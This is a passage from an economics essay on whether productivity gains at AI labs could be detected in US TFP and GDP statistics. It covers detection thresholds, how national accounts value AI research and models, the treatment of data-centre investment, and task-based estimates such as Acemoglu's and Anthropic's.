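The movements in TFP itself are larger. In the BLS series for private business, TFP rose by roughly 3% in 2021 and fell by roughly 1% in 2022. Changes in demand explain such swings better than changes in what firms know how to do. When demand falls, firms keep staff and machines that they do not fully use, so output drops by more than recorded inputs and measured TFP falls. When demand recovers, the same firms produce more with the staff they kept. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publish a version of TFP that tries to remove these changes in how hard firms use their workers and equipment, but it still varies a good deal from year to year.

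### A threshold for detection

Suppose that annual TFP growth typically deviates from its average by one percentage point. This is a standard deviation, and it is on the low side for the postwar United States, so it makes detection look easier than it is. Suppose also that the deviations in different years are independent and that economists know what average growth was before the labs sped up. The average over n years then has a typical error of 1/√n points. By the usual convention, a change stands out when it is at least twice the typical error:

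smallest visible change in annual growth = 2 / √n percentage points

Dividing this by the labs' share, and reversing the logarithm, gives the gain that the labs would need in each of the n years.

| Years of data | Smallest visible change in annual growth | Yearly gain needed, share 0.2% | Share 0.34% | Share 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | 22,000-fold | 360-fold | 55-fold |
| 4 | 1 point | 150-fold | 19-fold | 7.4-fold |
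| 16 | 0.5 points | 12-fold | 4.3-fold | 2.7-fold |

If the labs' share of GDP is 0.5%, doubling their productivity in a single year would raise growth by about a sixth of the smallest change that one year of data could reveal. A tenfold gain would raise it by a little over half of that change. If the labs doubled their productivity every year, annual growth would be 0.35 percentage points higher, and economists would need about 33 years of data to be confident of the increase.

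The assumptions mostly make the threshold too low. Economists can only estimate the earlier average, and if they do so from the previous twelve years, the four-year threshold rises from 1 point to about 1.15. The yearly gain needed at a share of 0.5% then rises from 7.4-fold to tenfold. Economists would also miss an increase exactly at the threshold half the time, because noise lowers the estimate as often as it raises it. For them to have an 80% chance of noticing the change within four years, the true increase would have to be 1.4 points a year, which would require a 16-fold gain in the labs every year.

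The assumption that years are independent is also doubtful. US productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s and fell back about ten years later, and economists still argue about the causes. Slow swings like these do not average out over four years, or even sixteen. Adjusting for the business cycle, however, could remove some of the noise. If that halved the standard deviation, the one-year threshold would fall to 1 point, but the labs would still need a 7.4-fold gain in that year.

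Even if GDP growth visibly rose, that would not show that faster progress inside the labs had caused it. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure over the next twelve months, which is about 0.2% of GDP from one customer. Construction firms and equipment makers produce more to meet such orders, so GDP can grow faster before any lab becomes more productive. BEA subtracts chips made abroad, which offsets some of this increase. TFP should in principle exclude the rest, because the data centres count as additional capital. In practice, a building boom also puts idle workers and machines to use, which raises measured TFP, as any recovery does.

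### If the labs' share keeps growing

All of these thresholds depend on the labs' sales being a small share of GDP, and that share has been growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $1.4 billion. OpenAI had about $3.8 billion, an estimate based on 凤凰网's report that its latest quarterly revenue was 2.6 times the year-earlier figure. Their combined sales rose fivefold in one year, from under 0.07% of GDP to 0.34%.

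Suppose that the combined share of all the labs starts at 0.5% and doubles each year. It would reach 8% in four years.

| Years from now | Labs' share of GDP | Rise in output if labs double their productivity that year | Gain needed for a visible change in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.35% | 55-fold |
| 1 | 1% | 0.69% | 7.4-fold |
| 2 | 2% | 1.4% | 2.7-fold |
| 3 | 4% | 2.8% | 65% |
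| 4 | 8% | 5.5% | 28% |

The required productivity gain falls steeply as the labs' share of GDP rises, because the share divides the exponent. At 0.5% of GDP, the labs would have to become 55 times as productive in a year to add two percentage points to growth, while at 8% they would have to become only a little over a quarter more productive. If the labs doubled their productivity in each of the first four years, they would add about 5% to national output in total, compared with 1.4% if their share had stayed at 0.5%.

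A rising share does not raise TFP by itself. It only magnifies whatever productivity gain the labs achieve.

If the two companies' share of GDP doubled every year, that would be a sharp slowdown from the recent pace. Their sales would have to grow by about 20% a quarter, allowing for GDP growth, and both companies' sales grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter. If their share kept rising fivefold each year, it would pass 8% of GDP in two years.

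There are good reasons to doubt that it will. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from about 144% in the spring to about a third of that in the summer. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that demand for the company's coding tool and other products is close to saturation. Price cuts also work against a rising share, unless customers buy proportionally more in response. And 8% of GDP is about $2.6 trillion a year in today's economy, twice the share that Baqaee and Farhi give for Walmart. Customers would be unlikely to spend that much unless AI did much of the work they now pay people to do.

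Anthropic's contracts are consistent with much slower growth and do not suggest that it is already preparing for sales in the trillions. According to EconoTimes, the company expects $451.6 billion of its purchase commitments and leases to fall due by the end of 2030, or about $108 billion a year. In the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure cost 55 cents for each dollar of revenue. At that ratio, the contracted computing would support sales of roughly $200 billion a year, or 0.6% of GDP. The contracts set only a minimum, since the company can sign more, and the total grew by over $5 billion in the week or so between two versions of its prospectus.

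A doubling of the labs' productivity within one year would cross the two-point threshold once their share reached about 2.9% of GDP. Starting from 0.5%, the share would reach that level in about two and a half years if it doubled every year, or about five if it doubled every two years. Because sales figures arrive every quarter and don't require estimates of quality or capital, forecasters could track the share long before productivity data could show whether the labs had sped up.

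## How national accounts record a lab's research and its models

Statisticians do not record the labs' gains in full, although the thresholds in the previous section assume they do. They value a lab's in-house research at cost, so a lab that makes three times as many discoveries for the same money looks no more productive than before. They also have no price index for AI services, so they cannot tell how much of a customer's payment is for a better model.

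### Where a dollar enters GDP

A dollar spent on AI can add to GDP immediately or only later, depending on who spends it and on what. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes how the US accounts record the main transactions.

| What the dollar buys | How statisticians classify it | When it adds to GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A household's chatbot subscription | Consumption | At once |
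| A law firm's access to a model | Intermediate input | When clients buy more or better legal work |
| A lab's training run | Investment in intellectual property | As the lab does the work |
| Imported chips for a data centre | Investment, minus an equal import | When the chips help produce services |

Each dollar a law firm pays for model access raises the lab's value added by about a dollar and lowers the firm's by a dollar. If the firm then does the same legal work with fewer paralegals, GDP stays the same until the paralegals find other work, although output per hour rises immediately.

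Coding assistants are a partial exception. BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019) counts software that a company writes for its own use as investment and values it at the cost of producing it. A bank's payment for a coding assistant therefore becomes part of the bank's recorded investment. But if the assistant lets the bank cut its programmers' hours, recorded investment falls by the pay for those hours.

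Nobody publishes figures on how much of the labs' output goes to final buyers. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that a large share does, since few ordinary firms had adopted AI when they wrote. Households seem to buy little of it. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth*, cites data from two banks suggesting that 2–3% of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month. With about 130 million households, that is at most $1.4 billion a year, while OpenAI and Anthropic sold $27 billion of services in a single quarter. The banks' customers may not be typical, but household spending would have to be many times higher to make up most of the labs' sales. Exports and research also count as final uses, so the share that goes to other firms as an intermediate input is uncertain.

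A training run adds to GDP because BEA began to count research and development as investment in 2013. BEA reasoned that research results, like machines, last for years, have an owner and help to produce other things. If OpenAI trains a model on Amazon's cloud, the computing it buys is an intermediate input into the research, and the research is a final product. Under the earlier rules, the research would have had no value of its own, and the training run would have added nothing to GDP until customers paid for the model.

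BEA counts equipment installed in the United States as investment wherever it was made, then subtracts imports so that GDP excludes foreign production. A $30,000 chip from Taiwan therefore adds $30,000 to both investment and imports, and GDP does not change. The chip starts to add to GDP when a US data centre uses it to produce something.

### Research valued at cost

When one company buys research from another, BEA values it at the price paid. But companies do most of their research for their own use, so it has no market price. BEA values this in-house research at the sum of its production costs, according to *Measuring R&D in the National Economic Accounting System* (2014). For an AI lab, those costs are mainly staff and computing. They include a return on buildings and equipment the company owns and uses for research, so a lab that owns its chips does not appear to do much less research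 than one that rents them.

To turn those costs into a quantity of research, statisticians need a deflator. They usually track the price of an unchanged product, such as a loaf of bread, from month to month. *Deflating Intangible Investment* (2021) points out that this is hard for innovation because researchers do something different each time. One substitute is an index of the cost of doing research, based largely on wages. Such an index assumes that research productivity never grows. If pay and spending both rise by 3%, the measured quantity of research stays the same by definition.

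BEA economists Robbins, Belay and colleagues (2012) tried to relax this assumption in *Industry-level Output Price Indexes for R&D* by subtracting the productivity growth of the whole nonfarm business sector from the growth in research costs. Between 1998 and 2007, costs rose by 2.7% a year and the adjusted index rose by 1.2%. The adjustment is 1.5 points a year for all research, whether a lab has doubled its speed or stopped making progress.

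The price index for research in BEA's *Gross Domestic Product* release rose from 119.4 in 2024 to 123.8 in 2025. If a lab spent $1 billion on research in each of those years and tripled its discoveries, adjusting its spending by this index would show its real research falling by about 3.6%.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Discoveries | 10 | 30 |
| Cost per discovery | $100 million | $33 million |
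| Official price index (2017 = 100) | 119.4 | 123.8 |
| Recorded real research, 2024 prices | $1 billion | $0.96 billion |
| Real research if discoveries were the unit | $1 billion | $3 billion |

The lab's recorded research fell by about 3.5% even though its research output tripled. If the lab had instead used AI to make the same ten discoveries at half the cost, its recorded research would have fallen by half. The previous section estimated that doubling the output of the research departments at Anthropic and OpenAI would raise GDP by 0.13% to 0.23% if statisticians recorded all the extra research. Under the actual rules, they would record almost none of it. However much research sped up, it could not reach the detection threshold this way unless the labs also spent more.

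Valuing research at cost is still defensible, because nobody has a good unit for discoveries. Counting findings would not measure their value, since one may be worth more than thirty others. Robbins and colleagues consider counting patents, but note that most have little private value while a few are worth a great deal. Another approach is to infer research productivity from its results. Corrado, Goodridge and Haskel, whose work Robbins and colleagues describe, compared British industries that do a lot of research with those that do little, and attributed the extra productivity growth of the first group to research. By their estimate, the price of British research fell by 7.5% a year between 1981 and 2005. If spending were constant, a deflator falling at that rate would show research growing by 8% a year, which is far more than the official method allows and far less than a tripling. Such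 a deflator would also come too late to help forecasters, since it depends on productivity gains that the research has already produced.

### What happens to the benefits later

Counting research as investment also changes where its later benefits appear. In BLS's *Contribution (1987-2016) and Stocks (1960-2016) of Research and Development (R&D)*, capital enters the TFP calculation as the services it provides during the year. BLS builds a stock of research by adding up past spending, adjusted for inflation and depreciation, and counts that stock as capital alongside machines and buildings.

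If research capital earns 5% of an economy's income and its stock grows by 20% a year, it accounts for one percentage point of annual output growth. That point would appear as TFP growth if statisticians ignored research capital. (Recording research as investment also raises measured output, so the net change in TFP can be smaller than a point.) A lab whose research spending grows quickly can therefore add to national output for years without adding to TFP, just as a company can by building more factories.

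When a lab makes more discoveries per dollar, its recorded stock of research still grows only as fast as its spending, so the extra discoveries do not count as capital. If they lead to better models that help a law firm produce more legal work, the additional output appears as TFP growth. That growth may appear at the law firm rather than the lab, and only once the firm's output rises. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that statisticians could easily attribute AI's gains to capital when they belong to TFP, or the reverse.

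### The 2025 standard

Countries base their accounts on a common standard, the System of National Accounts. The 2008 edition called for research to count as investment, and the United States adopted this change in 2013. The preparatory recommendations for the 2025 edition, summarised in the IMF's *AI Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, give AI its own "of which" line under computer software. They also classify data as a produced asset, so a company's spending on assembling long-lasting data can count as investment.

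For the United States, the new AI line would mostly relabel spending that BEA already records as investment in software or research. It would show how much companies invest in models, which no official figure does now, but not how much better this year's models are than last year's. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz list quality change among the problems that the new standard leaves open, along with valuing AI investment and tracking inputs that cross borders.

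### Korinek and McKelvey's "AI GDP"

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) make the most ambitious attempt to measure AI with its quality included. They calculate how many hours AI chips run in US data centres, using the power each type of chip draws and projections of the data centres' total power use for AI. They then multiply those hours by hourly rental prices to get the value of AI computing, which rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Data on chip sales give roughly consistent results.

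They then assume that half of the computing goes to training and research and half to inference, which means running finished models for users. They add a 50% markup to the inference half to get the revenue from AI services.

To turn this into a GDP figure, they imagine that all the data centres and AI research sit on an island that trades with the rest of the economy. The island sells AI services and builds up models as capital. It buys electricity and human labour, which they subtract as intermediate inputs. Its chip purchases count equally as investment and as imports, so they cancel out in GDP.

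| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for training and research ($ billion) | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| AI services ($ billion) | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Minus electricity and labour ($ billion) | 4.2 | 10.6 | 23.2 |
| **AI GDP, current prices ($ billion)** | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |
| **AI GDP, adjusted for quality (2023 = 100)** | 100 | 2,700 | 74,445 |

At current prices, AI GDP grew by nearly 145% a year, to about $251 billion in 2025. Adjusted for quality, it grew by about 2,600% a year, or 27-fold. Quality adjustment treats a better product at the same price as a fall in price. Almost all of the difference between the two growth rates comes from the price index for inference.

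To build that index, Korinek and McKelvey use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models. They group the models by benchmark performance and track the lowest price per token in each group. A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. At a given level of performance, the price per token fell by about 97% a year, or 35-fold. Models also used about 2.2 times as many tokens per answer each year, so the price of an answer fell by 94% a year, or 16-fold. For training, they use an earlier estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two-thirds a year.

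As an upper bound, they calculate that if these quality gains had passed fully into final output, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. The 4 extra points would have exceeded the economy's entire recorded growth in 2025.

The true effect was almost certainly far below this bound, and Korinek and McKelvey write that mismeasurement of AI is not yet large enough to alter headline GDP materially. Their index relies on the assumption that a model's value to buyers rises in proportion to its benchmark gains. They call this link uncertain, since customers may use a powerful model for a simple task or for one that hardly needs doing. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) adds that the value of extra speed and power diminishes. If a model already writes a user's emails well, the user gains little when it becomes 16 times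 cheaper.

The nominal figures are also estimates of what the computing ought to have earned. They put AI services at $164 billion in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $5 billion in the third quarter of that year, an annual pace of about $21 billion. Other companies' services and free use account for some of the gap, and Korinek and McKelvey regard the inclusion of free use as an advantage. But the even split between training and inference rests on anecdotes, and they have little information about profit margins. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research in other roles.)

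The 94% figure is the one-year fall in the price of performance that was already available a year ago. Many customers buy the newest model instead and pay about as much as before, which fits the much slower fall in Anthropic's average price, recently about 13% at an annual rate.

Korinek and McKelvey expect the problem to grow if AI begins to replace human labour broadly. People had to spend time and attention using earlier technologies such as faster semiconductors, which limited how much GDP statistics could miss. If buyers start comparing AI's price with a worker's wage, its price may stop collapsing, and growth in AI output could appear in GDP quite suddenly. This is a conjecture about future demand, and their data from 2023 to 2025 cannot test it.

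### Index numbers when prices collapse

Real GDP adds up quantities of very different things, so statisticians have to weight each one by its price in some year. The choice of year matters little when all prices change slowly, but it can determine measured growth when one price falls by more than 90% a year.

A fixed-base index uses the prices of a single year throughout. BEA used one until the mid-1990s and now uses a chained Fisher index. For each pair of neighbouring years, BEA calculates growth at the first year's prices and again at the second year's, takes the geometric mean of the two, and links the yearly results together.

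The methods can give widely different results, as Korinek and McKelvey's figures show. Suppose that between 2023 and 2025 AI GDP grows as they estimate, all of it goes to final buyers, and the rest of the economy produces a constant $29 trillion a year.

| Method | Growth in total real output, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Fixed base, 2023 prices | 107% |
| Chained Fisher index, yearly links | 7.1% |
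| Fixed base, 2025 prices | 0.9% |

At 2023 prices, AI output in 2025 would be worth $31.2 trillion, more than US GDP in 2023. People would have bought far less at those prices, so the first row greatly exaggerates the benefit. At 2025 prices, all the AI output of 2023 was worth only about $0.3 billion, and its growth since then adds very little to measured growth. The chained index falls between the two, with yearly steps of 2.0% and 5.0%, close to the upper bound of 2 and 4 points.

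Even the chained figure depends on how often statisticians update the prices. With a 27-fold increase between links, the two halves of the calculation for 2025 are 9.4% and 0.8%, so the result averages two poor estimates. If the weights changed continuously and AI grew steadily within each year, the total over two years would be about 2.7%, which would cut the upper bound by more than half using the same data. The previous section's formula, share of GDP × ln(gain), is the continuous version for a constant share.

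New goods cause a further problem, because a price index compares two prices and a capability that no earlier model had has no earlier price. Korinek and McKelvey add each new performance level to their index the month after it appears, so the index covers later price cuts but leaves out the gain from first having the capability. Economists can try to estimate the price at which demand would have been zero before the product existed, but this is mostly guesswork for a product that changes every few months. Hausman (1999), whom Korinek and McKelvey cite, found that leaving out mobile phones made the official price index for telecommunications rise about 2.3 points a year too fast. Leaving out new AI capabilities would make measured growth too low, though taking benchmarks at face value would make it too high.

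Some AI forecasters argue that real GDP would look smooth even through an enormous technological jump. After the jump, whatever AI makes abundant would be cheap and get a small weight in GDP, while the goods AI has not improved would stay expensive and dominate the total. A smooth GDP curve would then show steady growth in those unimproved goods, and would be poor evidence that technology itself advances smoothly.

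The last row of the table shows this effect, with a 744-fold increase in AI output recorded as growth of 0.9%. But the argument applies better to a fixed base year than to the chained index BEA now uses. With a fixed base, switching to a later year's prices changes the measured growth of earlier years. A chained index measures each year's growth using prices from only that year and the year before, so a later collapse in prices cannot erase growth already recorded. A smaller version of the problem remains. If an industry with a steady 1% share of GDP became a thousand times as productive, it would raise total output by about 7%, or about 0.7 percentage points a year over ten years. That extra growth would be visible in principle, but would give little indication of a thousandfold change. The argument also depends on there being important goods that AI does not make cheaper, so it weakens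 as AI transforms more of the economy.

### Data centres in GDP

Statisticians have much better information about AI's buildings and equipment than about its research. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts current spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. That is several times what the labs earn from customers. Most of the equipment is imported, so the spending adds much less than $840 billion to GDP.

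Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve estimate AI's contribution to GDP by adding up growth in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracting net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their figures for two quarters. Carpinelli and colleagues made a similar estimate for early 2025 using somewhat broader categories of technology.

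| Quarter | Estimate by | Contribution to annualised GDP growth before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | Carpinelli and colleagues | Over 1 point | 0.3 points |
| Q4 2025 | Soto and colleagues | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| Q1 2026 | Soto and colleagues | 1.18 points | 0.73 points |

Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. The calculation leaves out data-centre construction, but Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) notes that including it would not have changed the conclusion through 2025. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) attributes that quarter's GDP growth to investment, consumer spending and government spending, and reports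 that imports rose faster than in the quarter before.

Knightley's estimate is much larger, about a third of GDP growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, even after subtracting imports. He looks at a whole year rather than one quarter, and he assumes that nearly all recent growth in computer and software investment is due to AI. BEA has no separate category for AI, so every estimate depends on such choices. Quarterly figures are a poor guide to the trend because they swing with the timing of shipments. The year-long estimate probably includes a good deal of ordinary software.

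None of these accounting estimates shows what the economy would have done without the boom. Furman tries to estimate this with the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, and he assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports. In the simulation, the building boom raises GDP by about 0.3%. Including the rise in share prices, which makes households spend more, brings the total to 0.6%. Interest rates also rise in response, which holds back other investment. That fits the fall in private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres, from 16.8% of GDP to 16.1%.

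Furman's 0.3% excludes any productivity gain from AI, yet it is about as large as the previous section's 0.24% estimate for the effect of doubling productivity at OpenAI and Anthropic.

TFP statistics can separate the two effects only if they use accurate prices for computers. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) reports that official prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, after earlier falls, as demand for chips outran supply. If the price index misses some of the improvement in newer chips, statisticians record too little new capital. The output those chips produce then looks like TFP growth, even if nobody has found a better way of doing anything.

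### Proposals for a separate AI account

BEA sometimes groups scattered activities in a satellite account, a supplementary set of figures that uses the same methods as GDP. It has built these accounts for outdoor recreation and for the digital economy, which it estimated at 10% of GDP in 2022. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026), a paper by BEA staff, describes how the agency could build one for AI. Statisticians would choose the relevant product categories, estimate how much of each is AI, and trace that part through the industries that produce it.

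The second step is the hard one because BEA's detailed tables have no category that contains only AI. The categories for chips, software, computing services and research all combine AI with other things. Highfill and colleagues suggest using company reports, private market data and the pay of occupations such as data scientists to separate out the AI. They also note that the government collects no prices specifically for AI products, and that the choice of prices could change measured growth substantially.

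Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics*, urge agencies to begin now because such work is slow. The change to counting research as investment took decades from first proposal to adoption, and Highfill and colleagues expect adding AI questions to government surveys to take many years. A satellite account would give forecasters a reliable figure for the size of the AI industry, including the share of GDP that Hulten's theorem requires. But it would still value the labs' in-house research at cost if it kept BEA's current methods.

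## How Acemoglu's estimate uses the theorem

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied Hulten's theorem to the work that AI changes, rather than to the companies that sell AI. He predicted that AI would raise US TFP by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. Goldman Sachs had forecast 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth every year for a decade. That forecast is for labour productivity, which also rises with investment, but investment explains only a small part of the gap.

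The April 2024 working paper gave a slightly higher figure, 0.71%, which appears in the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The journal *Economic Policy* published the final version online in October 2024 and in print in 2025.

### From sectors to tasks

In Acemoglu's model, the economy produces a single final good from many tasks, such as writing a report or checking an invoice. Workers perform some of the tasks, and capital, which includes software, performs the rest. AI lowers the cost of a task either by taking it over or by helping the people who do it.

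Most tasks have no sales, since an accountant does not bill her own employer for each report. Acemoglu therefore weights a task by what it costs, as a share of GDP. In competitive markets, cost measures a task's contribution just as sales measured the mill's. The formula becomes

TFP gain = (cost of affected tasks / GDP) × average cost saving in those tasks

Suppose the affected tasks cost $4.60 of every $100 of GDP and AI makes them 14.4% cheaper. The economy saves 66 cents' worth of labour and capital, which can produce 66 cents' worth of something else, so TFP rises by 0.66%.

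The 4.6% task weight is about nine times the 0.5% of GDP used earlier as a generous weight for all the labs. A lab's weight applies when the lab gets better at producing AI services, while the task weight applies when customers get better at their own work, such as when a law firm drafts contracts faster.

### Where the 0.66% comes from

Acemoglu multiplies four numbers:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

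The 20% is the share of US work that AI could affect. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) rated how much of each occupation's work AI could perform, partly using GPT-4. Acemoglu weighted the occupations by their share of national wages. The ratings allow for expected improvements, such as software built on language models. They do not cover when AI will do the work or how much money it will save.

The 23% is the share of that work in which AI would cost firms less than the labour it would replace. It comes from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who compared the two costs at US firms for computer vision, which is software that interprets images. Multiplying 20% by 23% gives the 4.6%.

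The 27% is the average labour saving from two early studies of chatbots. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave professionals writing assignments and found that ChatGPT cut the time they needed by 40%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2023) followed customer-service staff at a US company as it introduced an assistant that suggested replies, and found that productivity rose by 14%.

The last number is labour's share of the cost of the affected work, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists as 53.5%. Office space and computers make up much of the rest, and Acemoglu assumes that AI does not make them cheaper. A 27% saving on 53.5% of the cost is a 14.4% saving overall. Haskel made the same adjustment for technologies that improve only labour.

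A total of 0.66% over ten years is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Economists would need about 900 years of data to detect an effect that small, using the earlier detection threshold.

GDP would rise somewhat more than TFP because firms invest more when they become more productive. Acemoglu estimates that GDP would rise by 0.93% to 1.16% over the decade, or by up to 1.56% if firms invest as heavily as they did for earlier automation. He adds that the extra investment does not by itself make people better off, since they consume less to fund it.

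### Tasks that are hard to learn

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because the experiments tested tasks that AI learns easily, where success is clear and does not depend much on circumstances. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success. AI has to learn these tasks mainly by imitating people, so Acemoglu expects smaller gains from them.

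Acemoglu classifies at most 73% of the exposed tasks as easy and assumes that the saving in hard tasks is a quarter as large as in easy ones. The average saving is then 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25, or about 80%, of its earlier value, and the estimated TFP gain falls from 0.66% to 0.53%. GDP rises by at most 0.90%.

The distinction has some support from METR's trial in which models failed to design useful AI evaluations, but the factor of one quarter has no such support. Acemoglu calls his assumptions here speculative, but they have little effect on the total. Even if AI saved nothing in hard tasks, the estimate would only fall to 0.48%.

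### Testing the inputs

The weakest input is the 23%. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) object that Acemoglu holds it fixed for ten years, as if AI would never get cheaper to use. Svanberg and colleagues also modelled falling costs. Using those projections, Aghion and Bunel estimate that if costs fell by 22% a year, in line with one estimate for computing costs, AI would be cost-effective in about half of the exposed tasks after ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%.

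Their other objection is that computer vision may be a poor guide to language models. Acemoglu himself gives a reason to agree, because his estimate of investment assumes that generative AI does not require its users to spend heavily. If that is right, the cost of installing a system should rule out fewer tasks than it does for computer vision.

Acemoglu tested some of this himself. His total comes to around 0.9% if he assumes cheaper chips, or if he uses the larger savings found in a study of programmers.

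The 27% could be too low, because it is based on chatbots that are now several generations old. Aghion and Bunel also note that the gain in the customer-service study grew from 14% in the first month to about 25% after three months. Peng and colleagues (2023) found a 56% gain among programmers, but Acemoglu left their study out of his main estimate because it tested one narrow task. The 27% could also be too high, because researchers tend to choose tasks that suit the technology. Anthropic mentions a randomised trial in which AI saved developers no time when they built complete software features.

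The table changes Acemoglu's inputs one at a time, except in the last row.

| Change | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Labour saving of 40% | 1.0% |
| AI pays in 50% of exposed tasks | 1.4% |
| AI pays in 80% of exposed tasks | 2.3% |
| 60% of work is exposed | 2.0% |
| AI does all exposed work without any labour | 10.7% |

The last row is an upper limit. If only 20% of work is exposed to AI, the formula cannot give much more than one percentage point a year for a decade, however good or cheap AI becomes. Forecasts of much faster growth therefore depend on AI being able to do far more of the economy's work.

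### Other estimates from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel put larger inputs into the formula and get 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, or 6.8% over ten years. That is 0.68 points a year, ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Their estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, depending on which studies they draw on.

Exposure accounts for the largest part of the tenfold difference, since 60% is three times Acemoglu's figure. The 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who looked at the abilities jobs require instead of the tasks workers perform. A job can draw on abilities that AI has without AI being able to save 40% of the labour in it. Aghion and Bunel also cite a task-based study that found 18.5%, close to Acemoglu's number. With 20% exposure and Aghion and Bunel's other inputs unchanged, the gain would be 0.23 points a year. That is probably a fairer correction to Acemoglu, because they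 make a much stronger case for raising his 23% than for raising his 20%.

They make a separate estimate from history. Annual labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points when European factories adopted electricity and by 0.8 points during the American computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI resembles either technology, its effect would be well above Acemoglu's figure. But this estimate assumes that AI will be as useful as electricity or computers, which is what a forecaster is trying to find out.

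Anthropic's estimate replaces the experiments with records of how people use its model, Claude. For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took the user with it. The typical time saving was about 80%. They weighted each task by the time workers spend on it and by the occupation's share of national wages, and counted no gain for tasks that did not appear in the conversations.

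They calculated that if the whole economy adopted the models of late 2025 over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year and TFP by an extra 1.1%.

Most of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Anthropic's comes from the size of the savings. His inputs imply a labour productivity gain of 4.6% × 27%, or 1.2%, over the decade. Anthropic's estimate is roughly 18%. Tamkin and McCrory measure savings in logarithms, and an 80% cut in time is 1.6 on that scale. Dividing 18% by 1.6 suggests that the tasks they count make up about 11% of wages, which is 2.4 times Acemoglu's share, while their saving per task is about six times his.

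About half of the result comes from using the logarithm. Without it, an 80% saving on the same tasks would give a gain of about 9%. The two calculations give about the same result for small savings, but for savings this large the answer depends on how spending shifts as the tasks get cheaper.

An 80% saving is also hard to reconcile with controlled trials. Tamkin and McCrory report that these trials found savings of 14% to 56%, and in some cases a loss of time. Claude has no record of the time people spend checking or fixing its work after a conversation ends. In a test on 1,000 software tasks, its estimates of task length had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude's estimates can therefore roughly separate long software tasks from short ones, but the test did not cover other occupations or the time saved.

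Anthropic reduced the estimate in January 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. In requests from other companies' software, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and 45% of those that would take more than five hours. Allowing for failures lowered the estimated labour productivity gain from 1.8 points a year to between 1.0 and 1.2. Also allowing for bottlenecks, the essential parts of a job that AI does not speed up, lowered it to between 0.6 and 0.8. This is equivalent to a TFP gain of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points a year, still at least five times Acemoglu's figure.

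The correction for failures may shrink as people learn to use AI. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that more experienced users are more likely to get a successful response. Some of that difference may exist because early adopters were better at using AI from the start.

Researchers at the Anthropic Institute and their co-authors later built a fuller model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives three scenarios for the years to 2030 and attaches no probabilities to them. The MIT Stone Center converted its results into annual rates and listed its inputs alongside the others. The paper measures savings in logarithms, so its figure of 0.80 means that a task becomes 55% cheaper.

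| Estimate | Exposed share | Share where AI is used | Saving | Labour share | TFP gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 0.27 | 53.5% | 0.07 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 0.40 | 57% | 0.68 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.12 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 0.51 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 2.10 points |

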